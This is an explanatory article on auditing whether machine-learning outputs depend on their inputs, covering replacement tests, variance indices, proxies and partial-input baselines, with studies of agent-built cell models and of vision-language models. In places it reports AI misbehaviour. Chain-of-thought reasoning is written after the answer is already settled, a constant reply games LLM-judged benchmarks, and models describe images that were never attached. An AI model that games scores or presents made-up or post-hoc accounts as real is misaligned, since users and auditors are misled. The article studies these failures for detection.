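# Auditing whether a model's output depends on its input

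## What it means for an output to depend on its input

An input-dependence audit tests whether a machine-learning model's output changes when its input changes, and which parts of the input affect it. People who rely on a model usually assume that its output depends on its input. A credit model's output should change with the applicant's finances, and a prediction of how cells react to a drug should change with the drug.

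A good test score does not show that a model's output depends on its input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, examined a model that AI agents had built to predict how cells respond to chemical compounds. On held-out data, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.3153. A second model, given only a profile of untreated cells and no compound, reached 0.3142. When the researchers swapped each compound for another, the predictions of the agents' model did not change.

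The reasons a model or its owner gives for an output may not be good evidence of what the output depends on. An explanation can be false even when the model responds properly to its input, or plausible even when the model ignores its input.

### Constant, invariant, dependent

We can treat a model as a function f that takes an input x from a set X of allowed inputs and returns an output f(x). The output depends on the input over X if f(x) ≠ f(x′) for some x and x′ in X. Otherwise, the output is constant over X. The answer can change with the choice of X. For example, a thermostat that never switches on between 20 and 25 degrees has a constant output over that range but may not have one over a wider range.

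Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. For these models, f(x) is therefore the probability distribution over outputs, and the output depends on the input if this distribution differs between two inputs.

Most audits concern a part u of the input x, and v denotes the rest. The model is invariant to u if replacing u while holding v fixed never changes the output, that is, if f(u, v) = f(u′, v) for all admissible values of u, u′ and v.

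A model can have some of these properties without others, as three models for a hypothetical lender show. Each takes an applicant's income (0 to 100), debt (0 to 40) and postcode as input. Model A refuses everyone. Model B approves applicants from northern postcodes and refuses those from southern ones. Model C approves applicants whose income minus debt exceeds 20 and refuses the rest.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
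|---|---|---|---|
| Income 90, debt 10, north | refuse | approve | approve |
| Income 90, debt 10, south | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Income 15, debt 0, north | refuse | approve | refuse |

Model A is constant, while Model B's decision changes between the first two rows. But Model B's decision is predetermined with respect to income, because for a given postcode, no income from 0 to 100 changes it. An auditor who checked only whether the output ever varies would pass Model B, even though an applicant could not change the decision by raising her income.

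Lenders have used rules of this kind. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations, until June 2023 the company automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay. Earnest denied the Attorney General's allegations of unlawful conduct and settled. Income does not affect the result for an applicant refused under such a rule, though it may matter a good deal for another applicant.

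This difference between applicants illustrates local and global dependence. Local dependence concerns whether changing the debt of a particular applicant can change the decision, while global claims concern all inputs. Model C approves every applicant with an income above 60 and refuses every applicant with an income of 20 or less, at any admissible debt. For these applicants, the output is locally invariant to debt. Between those incomes, changing the debt can change the decision, so Model C as a whole does depend on debt. Changing income can change the decision for every applicant, because raising it above 60 always leads to approval and lowering it to 20 or less always leads to refusal.

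A model's output can also depend on its input even if changing any single feature of a given input leaves the output the same. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of twenty warning flags. An applicant with two flags would still be refused after clearing either one, but would be approved after clearing both. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick therefore measure the joint influence of sets of inputs as well as the influence of each input alone.

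An example from the same paper shows why past decisions are a poor guide to dependence. A moving company hires staff using a classifier that receives gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the hiring decision. When the analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same, but doing this with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The classifier makes no use of gender, even though gender correlates with its decisions. Model B could mislead in the same way. If northern applicants earn more, its approvals will correlate with income even though the model is invariant to income.

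Dependence is a fairly weak property, and it is easy to confuse with one weaker and one stronger property. In their study of cell models, Li and colleagues ask separately whether an input can enter the computation, whether the fitted predictions depend on it, and whether that dependence improves the predictions. Of 48 models they sampled, 47 changed their predictions in both held-out data sets when the compound changed, but only 20 had clearly lower error in both when given the right compound. The Earnest settlement also separates the first two properties, defining "Inputs" as features that a model considers and uses, and "Weighted Inputs" as those that also affect the overall score.

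### Why independence is harder to establish

Two queries can prove dependence. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, use the term responsive pair for two inputs that agree in everything except one feature and receive different predictions. One responsive pair is enough to show that a model is sensitive to that feature. For Model C, an applicant with income 50 and debt 35 gets a refusal, and the same applicant with income 56 gets approval. Nothing learned later can undo that finding. (With a language model, one answer to each question is not enough, and the auditor has to compare probabilities or repeated samples.)

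Independence is harder to establish than dependence, because identical outputs by themselves prove it only if the auditor has tried every possible input. Suppose an auditor sends a million different applications to Model A and receives a million refusals. A model that refuses everyone except applicants with an income of 73, a debt of 12 and one particular postcode would give the same results, unless the auditor happened to send the one application it accepts. With 101 possible incomes, 41 possible debts and 1,000 postcodes, there are 4,141,000 possible applications, and the auditor could in principle try them all. This is impossible if income can take any value on a continuous scale. Repeated random queries can still put a statistical bound on how common exceptions are, and a formal proof from the model's internals can rule them out.

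The exceptions can be realistic. For a function with yes-or-no inputs, the influence of an input is the fraction of all cases in which flipping it flips the output. Banakh and Michno (2026), in *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis*, contrast two standard examples. In a "dictatorship", such as Model B, one input decides the output, so its influence is 1 and that of every other input is 0. The other example is the maximum function, which describes the lender with the warning flags. A given flag changes the decision only when all the others are clear, so with n flags its influence is 2^(1−n), or about one in 524,000 for twenty flags. The decision depends on every flag, but an auditor who drew cases uniformly at random and flipped one flag in each would most likely see no change in the first hundred thousand tries.

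In the cell study, Li and colleagues accordingly say that a zero difference shows "invariance on the tested replacements". They also found a reason for it in the source code. The compound was supposed to affect the output through an attention step, which blends a set of stored items in proportions that the compound determines. Because the set contained a single item, its proportion was always 1, so no compound, tested or not, could affect the output through this step. The source code finding didn't settle whether the compound could affect the output by some other route, and the evidence on that is the replacement test.

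### Defaults, shortcuts and answers settled early

An output can be fixed in advance in several ways, and they call for different tests.

A default, or prior, is the output a model tends to give whatever the case, often because it was common in training. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes how, in the extreme case, a classifier on very unbalanced data can end up always predicting the majority class, with deceptively high accuracy. If 95 of every 100 past applications ended in refusal, Model A agrees with the record 95% of the time by refusing every application.

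The same paper points out that accuracy, the usual measure in benchmark studies, favours such predictions. The problem extends well beyond simple classifiers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models that answer questions about images by adding a leg to pictures of familiar animals and asking how many legs each animal had. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were right 2.12% of the time on average, apparently because they answered from what they had memorised about birds and mammals. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that worked examples in the prompt can help models overcome such defaults. The examples helped most on images that contradict the prior, and they shifted the model's attention towards the parts of the image that support the correct answer.

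A model's default answer is harder to notice when it is correct. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that many chatbots got wrong, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model that always recommends driving also gets it right. The paper therefore pairs each question with a version that removes the hidden requirement, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The paired score is how often the model picks the option the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, minus how often it picks that option when the requirement is removed. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, whichever option it prefers. Over 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked that option every time the requirement applied and 18% of the time when it did not. It ranked first of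 ten models on ordinary accuracy and fourth on the paired score.

When a model relies on a shortcut, its output does depend on the input, but on a feature with no proper bearing on the task. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from pen markings on X-rays. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a statistical one. It divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use.

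This definition fits the pen markings if another hospital does not mark its X-rays. It fits Model B less well, because postcode might keep predicting repayment for decades and a lender might still be wrong to use it. Whether a model should use a feature for a task is partly a legal or moral judgement, which cannot be settled by comparing training data with later data.

The remaining case arises with language models that write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call an answer pre-committed if the model has determined it before the reasoning begins. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer from the last position before the reasoning. On most of their tasks the probes had an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is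 perfect). The probes did worse on logical deduction, where the written reasoning helped the models most. A pre-committed answer may depend on the question as it should, but it does not depend on the reasoning that appears to lead up to it.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that even a strong reading of the final answer does not show when the model committed to it. In a small experiment that illustrates this, reported in *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to the open model Qwen3-8B, which recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Just before the model stated its recommendation, a tool for reading activations returned "walk" in most of the runs examined, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving. If the reading was right, the model was leaning towards an answer it did not give in those five runs. *When Does a Language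 Model Commit?* (2026) places commitment at the point where the model's own preference among the answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is correct.

An auditor tests for a default by changing facts that should affect the output and checking whether it stays the same. She can detect a shortcut by checking whether the output changes when she alters something that shouldn't matter. To test for a pre-committed answer, she has to keep the question the same and alter the reasoning, or look inside the model.

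### Explanations and access

Attribution scores explain an output by giving each feature a number for its share in it. For Model B, a sound method would give income and debt scores of zero. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input, usually the closest one, that would have received a different output. For the applicant whom Model C refuses at income 50 and debt 35, the closest counterfactual is an income just above 52.5 with a debt just below 32.5. No counterfactual exists for Model A. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a similar account, of how far a change in a person's data would have changed the result, may sufficiently explain her credit profile.

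A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the output whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines sufficiency both for a single input and for all inputs. For Model B, the postcode is sufficient for every input. For Model A, the empty set is sufficient, which means the output is constant.

Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences, such as a lender's refusal letter or a chain of thought. Their form doesn't guarantee that they describe the computation that produced the output. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's staff chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu, and picked another reason when the real one wasn't listed. In the Austrian case, according to the referring court, the information the credit assessor gave the customer showed very good credit standing, but the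 profiling actually used had led to her being refused a phone contract at €10 a month.

An auditor's access determines how much of this she can check. With black-box access, she can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes a third kind, outside-the-box access, which covers material such as code, training data and internal evaluation results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Yadav and colleagues study an arrangement between black-box and white-box access, in which the owner keeps the model secret but returns an explanation with every output. Their main results assume the owner is truthful.

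In principle, black-box access is enough to determine whether a model's output depends on its input, because two models that give the same output for every input also depend on their inputs in the same way. But it does not always show how a model reached its answer. For example, two language models could give identical answers to every question even though one works through its written reasoning and the other ignores it. An auditor who saw only the questions and answers could not tell them apart.

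## Replacing the input and measuring whether the output changes

A replacement test swaps all or part of a model's input for something else and measures whether the output changes. The test requires only black-box access and works in much the same way for a credit model, a cell model or a chatbot.

### The test step by step

The auditor picks the part of the input she wants to test and a distribution of replacement values for it. She runs the model on a real case and records the output. Then she replaces the original value with a substitute drawn from the distribution, keeps the rest of the input the same, and runs the model again without retraining it. She measures the distance between the two outputs and averages it over many cases and substitutes. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance can be 1 if the decision flips and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the fraction of substitutions that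 flip the decision. For a numerical output, the squared difference is a common choice.

Model C approves loan applicants whose income minus debt exceeds 20, so it refuses the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 35. If the auditor replaces her income with a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the decision changes for the 45 values above 55, about 45% of the time. If the auditor instead replaces her debt with a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 40, the decision changes for the 30 values below 30, about 73% of the time. For this applicant, debt has more influence than income. But these figures depend on the replacement distribution as much as on the model. If the auditor drew incomes only from 40 to 55, the decision would never change.

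Datta and colleagues give the test a general form. They draw a second case U from the same population as the real case X, independently of it, and move the value of feature i from U into X. The influence of feature i on a quantity of interest Q is then

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X₋ᵢUᵢ is the case after the swap. Q can be one person's chance of approval, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between the approval rates of two groups.

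The choice of Q matters because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. If a swap turns ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals, the approval rate stays the same, so the feature's influence on it is zero even though twenty decisions changed. The auditor can avoid this by using another measure from the same paper, the probability that replacing the feature changes the decision a person received.

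Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk et al., 2016) describes the usual practice as replacing a feature with random noise and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. A fall in accuracy proves that the outputs changed, but a swap can also change many outputs without changing accuracy, for example by correcting as many errors as it introduces. An auditor should therefore compare the original outputs with the new ones before comparing either with the right answers.

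### What a run of identical outputs shows

Suppose the auditor draws 300 independent pairs of a case and a substitute, and the output doesn't change in any of them. If r is the true rate of change under her replacement distribution, the chance of seeing no change in n independent pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1% and n at 300, this is about 0.049. If r were 1% or more, she would see no changes in 300 pairs less than 5% of the time, so she can say with 95% confidence that r is below about 1%.

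For other sample sizes, setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. She would need about 3,000 pairs to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

The output can depend on the input and still satisfy this bound. For the lender with twenty warning flags, each flag decides about one case in 524,000, so the auditor would need to flip a given flag in around 1.6 million cases for a 95% chance of seeing the output change at least once.

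The bound also covers only the inputs that the replacement distribution produces, weighted by how often it produces them. If a model uses income only for applicants from one small town, and that town supplies one application in a thousand, the overall rate of change can be at most 0.1%, even if replacing income changes the decision for every applicant who lives there.

The pairs also have to be independent. Three hundred variations on one applicant's file are a good test only of how the model treats that applicant. Li and colleagues shuffled the compounds 32 times for each trained cell model and counted the shuffles as repeated measurements of one model. They checked their statistics on 6,400 simulated data sets with known true effects. When the input changed the predictions without improving them, error bars based on the shuffles alone were about right for the data set being tested, but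 far too often failed to include the true effect in the wider population.

An auditor can learn more from each query if the model returns a score as well as a decision. If changing an applicant's income moves their credit score from 0.31 to 0.34, the model may still refuse the application, but the change in score proves that the score depends on income.

### Models that sample their answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a new answer after a swap may not be caused by the swap. The auditor has to compare how much the outputs vary between inputs with how much they vary when the same input is repeated.

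Suppose a lender screens applications with a chatbot. The auditor submits one application 20 times and gets 14 approvals. She then changes only the income, submits the new version 20 times and gets 6. If income made no difference, all 40 answers would come from the same distribution, and the 20 approvals would fall on the two versions at random. The chance that exactly k of them fall on the first version is C(20, k)² / C(40, 20), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for k from 14 to 20 gives 0.0128, and so does adding it up for k from 0 to 6. The probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance is therefore about 0.026. This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, gives fairly good evidence that the chatbot's answer to this application depends on income.

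A single swap would have been almost useless. If the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, the answers to the two versions will differ 58% of the time. Two answers to the same version will differ 42% of the time, so the change in income accounts for only 16 percentage points.

The same subtraction works for free text if the auditor has a numerical measure of the distance between two texts. She takes the average distance between answers to different inputs and subtracts the average distance between answers to the same input. She then shuffles the answers between the two inputs many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large.

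A statistically insignificant result in such a test doesn't show that the output is independent of the input. With 12 approvals out of 20 against 8 out of 20, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.34, although the true rates could easily be 60% and 40%. False alarms become likely when the auditor tests many features. If she tests 20 irrelevant ones with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is up to 64%. If the model's owner provides the probabilities of the possible answers, she can compare those directly and avoid most of these errors.

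### Features that matter only together

Auditors often want one number for how much a feature matters across all inputs. Two standard measures, both usually called Sobol indices, split up the variance of the output Y on the assumption that the features are independent of each other. The first-order index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To compute it, the auditor fixes the feature at some value, averages the output over everything else, and checks how much this average moves as she changes the value. The total-effect index is

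Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the other features. Here she fixes everything else and measures how much the output still varies with feature i.

A variable's first-order index can be 0 even when its total-effect index is 1. Suppose the input is two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time, so its variance is 1/4. If we fix the first bit at 0, the output equals the second bit, and if we fix it at 1, the output is the opposite of the second bit. The output averages 1/2 in both cases, so the first bit's first-order index is 0. If we instead fix the second bit and let the first vary, the output's variance is still 1/4, so the first bit's total-effect index is 1. By symmetry, the second bit has the same indices.

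The table adds two of the lenders from the previous section. It assumes that income is uniform between 0 and 100, debt is uniform between 0 and 40, and half the applicants live in the north.

| Function | Feature | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | either bit | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | income | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | income | 0.72 | 0.94 |
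| Model C | debt | 0.06 | 0.28 |

In Model C, debt has a negligible first-order index, although it considerably affects the output for applicants with incomes between the very high and the very low. It has no effect at those extremes. Most of debt's influence appears only in its total-effect index. Neither index is defined for Model A, because its output is constant and has no variance to split.

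Only the total effect can support a claim of invariance. If it is zero, the output does not change with feature i, except perhaps on inputs that have zero probability of occurring. When the features are independent, the total effect equals the average squared change in the output after randomly replacing feature i, divided by twice the output's variance, so the replacement test estimates it directly.

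The partial dependence plot, a popular chart, shows the model's output for each value of one feature, averaged over the other features in a data set. Like the first-order index, it can miss dependence. For the exclusive-or, the plot of either bit is a flat line at 1/2, although the output depends on both. Hansen and Loftus (2023) warn in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that these plots work best when the features' effects add up, and can hide dependence when the features interact. An outside auditor usually can't tell which is the case. Drawing a separate line for each case in the data, instead of the average, can reveal such dependence. For the exclusive-or, half of these lines would rise and half would fall.

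Hansen and Loftus illustrate the problem with a simulated hiring system for 2,000 job seekers. Age raises the chance of an interview for one gender and lowers it for the other, so averaging over both would blur the effect. Only 42% of the job seekers apply, 23% of one gender and 63% of the other, and the hiring model learns only from applicants. A plot made from the training data therefore differs from one made for the whole population. Hansen and Loftus doubt that auditors can draw valid conclusions in high-stakes cases from any method that uses only inputs and outputs. That doubt is too strong for the narrow question of whether an output depends on an input, which two cases can settle if they differ only in that input and get different outputs. But it is reasonable for fairness audits, which also require knowing where the data came from.

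### Correlated features and unrealistic substitutes

Datta and colleagues deliberately draw substitutes independently of the rest of the input. In their moving company example, this breaks the link between gender and lifting ability, so the analyst can see which of the two the classifier uses. But it also produces cases that do not exist. If an auditor replaces a retired applicant's age with 19, the file still shows forty years of employment. The training data probably contained nothing like this, so she may learn little about real applicants from the model's output. In the terms of the previous section, she has found a responsive pair, but one member lies outside the set of admissible inputs. Image auditors have the same problem, since a picture with a region blanked out is itself unusual.

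The alternative is to draw the substitute value from people who resemble the applicant in every other respect. This keeps the new cases realistic, but the test fails when two features carry the same information. Suppose a lender receives both monthly and annual income. Anyone with the same annual income also has the same monthly income, so the draw always returns the original value. Both features would appear to have no influence, even if the lender decided on income alone.

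Drawing a feature's replacement value independently of the rest of the input shows what the model does with the feature, while drawing a value that matches the rest of the input shows what information the feature adds to it. When features duplicate each other, the auditor should replace them together, which is why Datta and colleagues define influence for sets of features. They also average a feature's extra contribution over many sets using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that some attribution scores also use.

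In most cases, Li and colleagues tested their cell models by swapping compounds only between samples that shared the same profile of untreated cells, and they kept the dose. This could still pair a compound with a dose at which nobody had tested it. They therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that occur in the data under matching conditions, which left 3,341 of 4,380 samples in one held-out set and 2,927 of 3,878 in the other.

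The dose itself had almost no realistic substitutes, because in one part of the data no compound appeared at a second dose, and in the other only 14 samples could be used. The researchers report that the effect of dose cannot be identified from this data set. This is better than reporting zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the output does not depend on dose.

### Proxies

In a discrimination case, a replacement test can miss the influence people care about most, because the model may never receive the sensitive attribute. Adler and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used the postcode, which largely reveals race in a segregated city. Replacing race doesn't change the output, because race isn't in the input. Replacing race and postcode together shows their joint influence, but it also removes whatever else the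 postcode indicates about a loan, and it misses any other features that partly reveal race. Hansen and Loftus point out that a partial dependence plot has the same limitation, because it can only show features that the model receives.

Adler and colleagues call the effect of race through the postcode indirect influence. To measure it, they change the remaining features just enough that nobody could predict race from them, then run the unchanged model on the altered data. The fall in accuracy is the indirect influence. They measure predictability with the balanced error rate, which gives each group's error equal weight, so always guessing the larger group scores no better than chance.

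For a numerical feature, the procedure alters values rank by rank. For example, a lender might approve everyone with an income above 50 without knowing which of two groups an applicant belongs to. Three applicants from the first group earn 20, 40 and 60, and three from the second earn 40, 60 and 80. The procedure gives the lowest earner in each group the median of the two groups' lowest incomes, which is 30. The middle earners likewise get 50 and the top earners get 70. Both groups now have the same incomes, so you can no longer infer an applicant's group from their income, but the order within each group is unchanged.

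Suppose the lender's original decisions were all correct. On the altered incomes, it makes one error in six decisions, because it refuses the applicant from the second group who earned 60 and now appears to earn 50. Group membership therefore has an indirect influence of 1/6 on this lender's decisions, although it was never an input.

The procedure alters one feature at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this may not remove all influence. Several altered features together might still reveal the group. The result shows only that the model benefits from information that overlaps with group membership. In the example, this information is income, which a lender may have good reason to use.

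An auditor can use the influence measure of Datta and colleagues to find which of the model's inputs produces the gap between groups. In the example, the lender approves one of three applicants in the first group and two of three in the second. If the auditor replaces each income with one drawn at random from all six applicants, both groups have an expected approval rate of one half and the gap disappears, so income accounts for all of it. Adler and colleagues say that such measures can sometimes detect a proxy, but their rankings of features generally don't reflect the proxy relationships. The measure of Datta and colleagues is therefore useful when the auditor suspects a particular input. If the auditor suspects a particular attribute but doesn't know how it enters the model, the method of Adler and colleagues can be used instead.

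### CellAudit

In their cell study, Li and colleagues thoroughly apply replacement tests to models that AI agents built. They use a procedure called CellAudit to answer the three questions from the previous section about each input that a model is supposed to use: whether the input can enter the computation, whether the predictions depend on it, and whether it improves them. To answer the last question, they measure the error against the observed response with the correct input and with a substitute. If the correct input helps, the error is larger with the substitute.

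The main data set covers 20,081 combinations of a compound and a dose. For each one, a model receives a profile of untreated cells from the same laboratory plate, the compound's chemical structure, and the dose. It must predict 1,678 measurements of the treated cells' appearance and gene activity. The agents wrote the code for a model, saw its score on a separate part of the data, and revised the model, producing up to ten models per run. The researchers then tested the selected models on compounds from chemical families that neither the models nor the agents had seen.

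The design from the previous section scored best, at 0.3153, compared with 0.3142 for a model that received only untreated cells. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0005 to +0.0027, so the difference could well be zero. The researchers trained the design five times, and replacing the compound left every copy's predictions exactly the same. Replacing the profile of untreated cells lowered the correlation by about 0.2. To check that the test could detect a response to compounds, they also ran it on a model that received only the compound. Replacing the compound lowered that model's correlation.

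They also considered whether the data could be the cause, because the same untreated cells served both as an input and as the reference for measuring the response. When they used different cells for each purpose, the scores were 0.3193 and 0.3185, and the selected design's output still did not depend on the compound at all.

The code check traced the fault to the attention step described in the previous section, in which a single stored item always received the full weight. The checker found such a step in 32 of the 193 working models that the same agent system produced across two data sets, and in none of the models from three other agent systems.

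All but one of the 48 models in the sample responded to the compound. The exception's predictions never changed, although the code check had found a working route for the compound in that model. An auditor who only read the code would have passed it.

In the sample, 20 of the 24 models on the larger data set made clearly better predictions with the right compound, compared with none of the 24 on the smaller one. The smaller set has about a tenth as many samples, which makes a small benefit harder to detect, so the lack of a clear improvement there is weak evidence that these models gain nothing.

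Another result suggests why the search ended with a model that ignored its main input. The researchers trained a simple network on different subsets of the inputs. On unfamiliar chemical families, it scored 0.3145 with untreated cells alone and a worse 0.2840 with the compound and dose added. A search that selects models only by their score will tend to keep models that ignore an input like this.

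When the researchers forced every model to have a working path for the compound, the predictions depended on it, but the average score fell to 0.2922. They did better by freezing the model that takes only untreated cells as input and training a second part to correct it using the compound. These models averaged 0.3173, slightly above the 0.3145 of the frozen part alone, and replacing the compound lowered the correlation by about 0.005. The benefit is real but tiny, and none of the ten models passed a stricter test, which compares the benefit with the random variation between shuffles.

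On a different data set, some agents received the audit results along with the scores. Their models had 6% to 10% less error than those of agents that received only the scores. With five pairs of runs, the difference could be due to chance.

A finding that a model depends on its input may not hold after retraining, so certifying a design once does not cover versions later retrained on new data. The researchers took designs they had developed on one collection of cells and retrained them on an independent one. All 50 retrained models passed the test for using the dose, but none passed the test for using the identity of the compound, although many of the designs had passed that test on the original collection.

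### Models that barely beat an average

The cell model performed about as well as a model that was not given the compound, which fits a wider pattern in cell biology. In several studies, a constant prediction has done surprisingly well compared with models that predict the effect of altering a gene. The constant is usually the average effect over all the genes in the training data.

The choice of score explains part of this. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) tested GEARS, a neural network that uses a graph of relations between genes, on 509 gene alterations absent from its training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity of 5,000 genes. But altering one gene usually leaves most others unchanged, so predicting no change would also correlate very well. When Gao scored only the change from untreated cells, the network's correlation was 0.076, while the constant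 average reached 0.267. Training the network to predict the change raised its score to 0.179, still below the constant average.

Newer models do better, but mainly when the effects they predict resemble those in the training data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, tested three predictors built on large pretrained models of cells. Scored on the change, they averaged between 0.337 and 0.438, against 0.257 for the constant. For alterations whose effects resembled nothing in the training data, they fell to between 0.07 and 0.14, and the constant scored 0.07. On those alterations, a simple linear regression on the same inputs did slightly better than all three. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, likewise found that in unfamiliar cell types, a linear model outperformed existing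 methods that used no outside biological knowledge.

In *PerturBench*, Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) built a partial-input baseline, a model that knows the type of cell but not what the experimenters did to it. Its average error in predicting the effects of drugs was 0.023, the same as that of one of the published designs they tested. They therefore added a measure on which a model can't do well by making the same prediction for every drug. For each drug, they calculate the share of predictions for other drugs that are at least as close to the observed result as the prediction for the drug itself. A perfect model scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The baseline scored 0.50 and the published design 0.17, so only the published design could tell the drugs apart. Fixed outputs can also do well outside biology. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a model that gave the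 same reply to every instruction earned top-ranked scores on benchmarks judged by language models.

A model can be less accurate than a constant prediction and still depend on its input. Li and colleagues ran a replacement test on GEARS, using data on cells with two altered genes. Exchanging one pair of genes for another lowered the correlation by 0.30 in one held-out part of the data and 0.36 in the other, so the predictions depended on the genes. Comparing a model with the average can't distinguish a strong but wrong response to the input from no response at all. The constant's success is also disputed. Li and colleagues cite other studies that find real gains over simple baselines when the measure of accuracy is well calibrated.

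## Removing the part of the input that should matter

In the cell study, a model that never received the compound scored almost as well as one that did. The accuracy of such a partial-input baseline measures how well the remaining input alone predicts the answer. Researchers who work on language and images make the same comparison by removing the image, the question or the premise and measuring how far accuracy falls.

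### Partial-input baselines

An auditor can remove part of the input and train a new model on the rest, or she can query the audited model with that part missing. The new model's accuracy shows how well the remaining input predicts the answer in that dataset, but the new model can learn patterns that the audited model never picked up. Querying the audited model shows how it behaves when part of the input is missing, which may differ from how it behaves when the input is complete. With either method, the auditor should compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy on the full input and with the accuracy of guessing or always giving the most common answer.

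The method became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise. Yet *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that on SNLI, a data set of 570,000 pairs, a classifier that read only the hypotheses was 35 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Paid workers had written a hypothesis for each label, and their wording revealed the labels.

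Question-only tests play the same role for models that answer questions about images, where research on the problem goes back to at least 2017. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave 15 open models multiple-choice questions about diagrams, with a blank image in place of each diagram. They had already discarded questions that a model could answer without the diagram, but some models still did about as well as they did with it. Larger models tended to benefit less from the wording of the questions. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters, asked which colour stood for the channel ITV4 in a graph it could not see, reasoned that the colour would be distinct from the others and correctly chose teal.

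A low score without the image can mislead as well. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o got 3.4% without it, mainly because it often declined to answer. Much of the difference between the models comes from how they respond to a missing image, so the larger fall in GPT-4o's accuracy is not enough to show that it relied on images far more than GPT-5 did.

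### The Mirage study

The best-known study of this kind is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to leading models with no image attached and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models did neither in over 60% of cases. The researchers call this behaviour a mirage. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the text of a Texas number plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

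The rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat interfaces, the models detected the missing image more often, but not when the message stated that it had one attachment. The researchers also used such a message to ask Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The diagnoses were skewed towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails unnoticed, a patient could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

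The researchers then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

This ratio counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 specialist medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%. After subtracting that from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 52.5% of its advantage over guessing, which is still substantial but less than the ratio suggests. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 70% accuracy that guessed at random without the image would still get a ratio of 71%.

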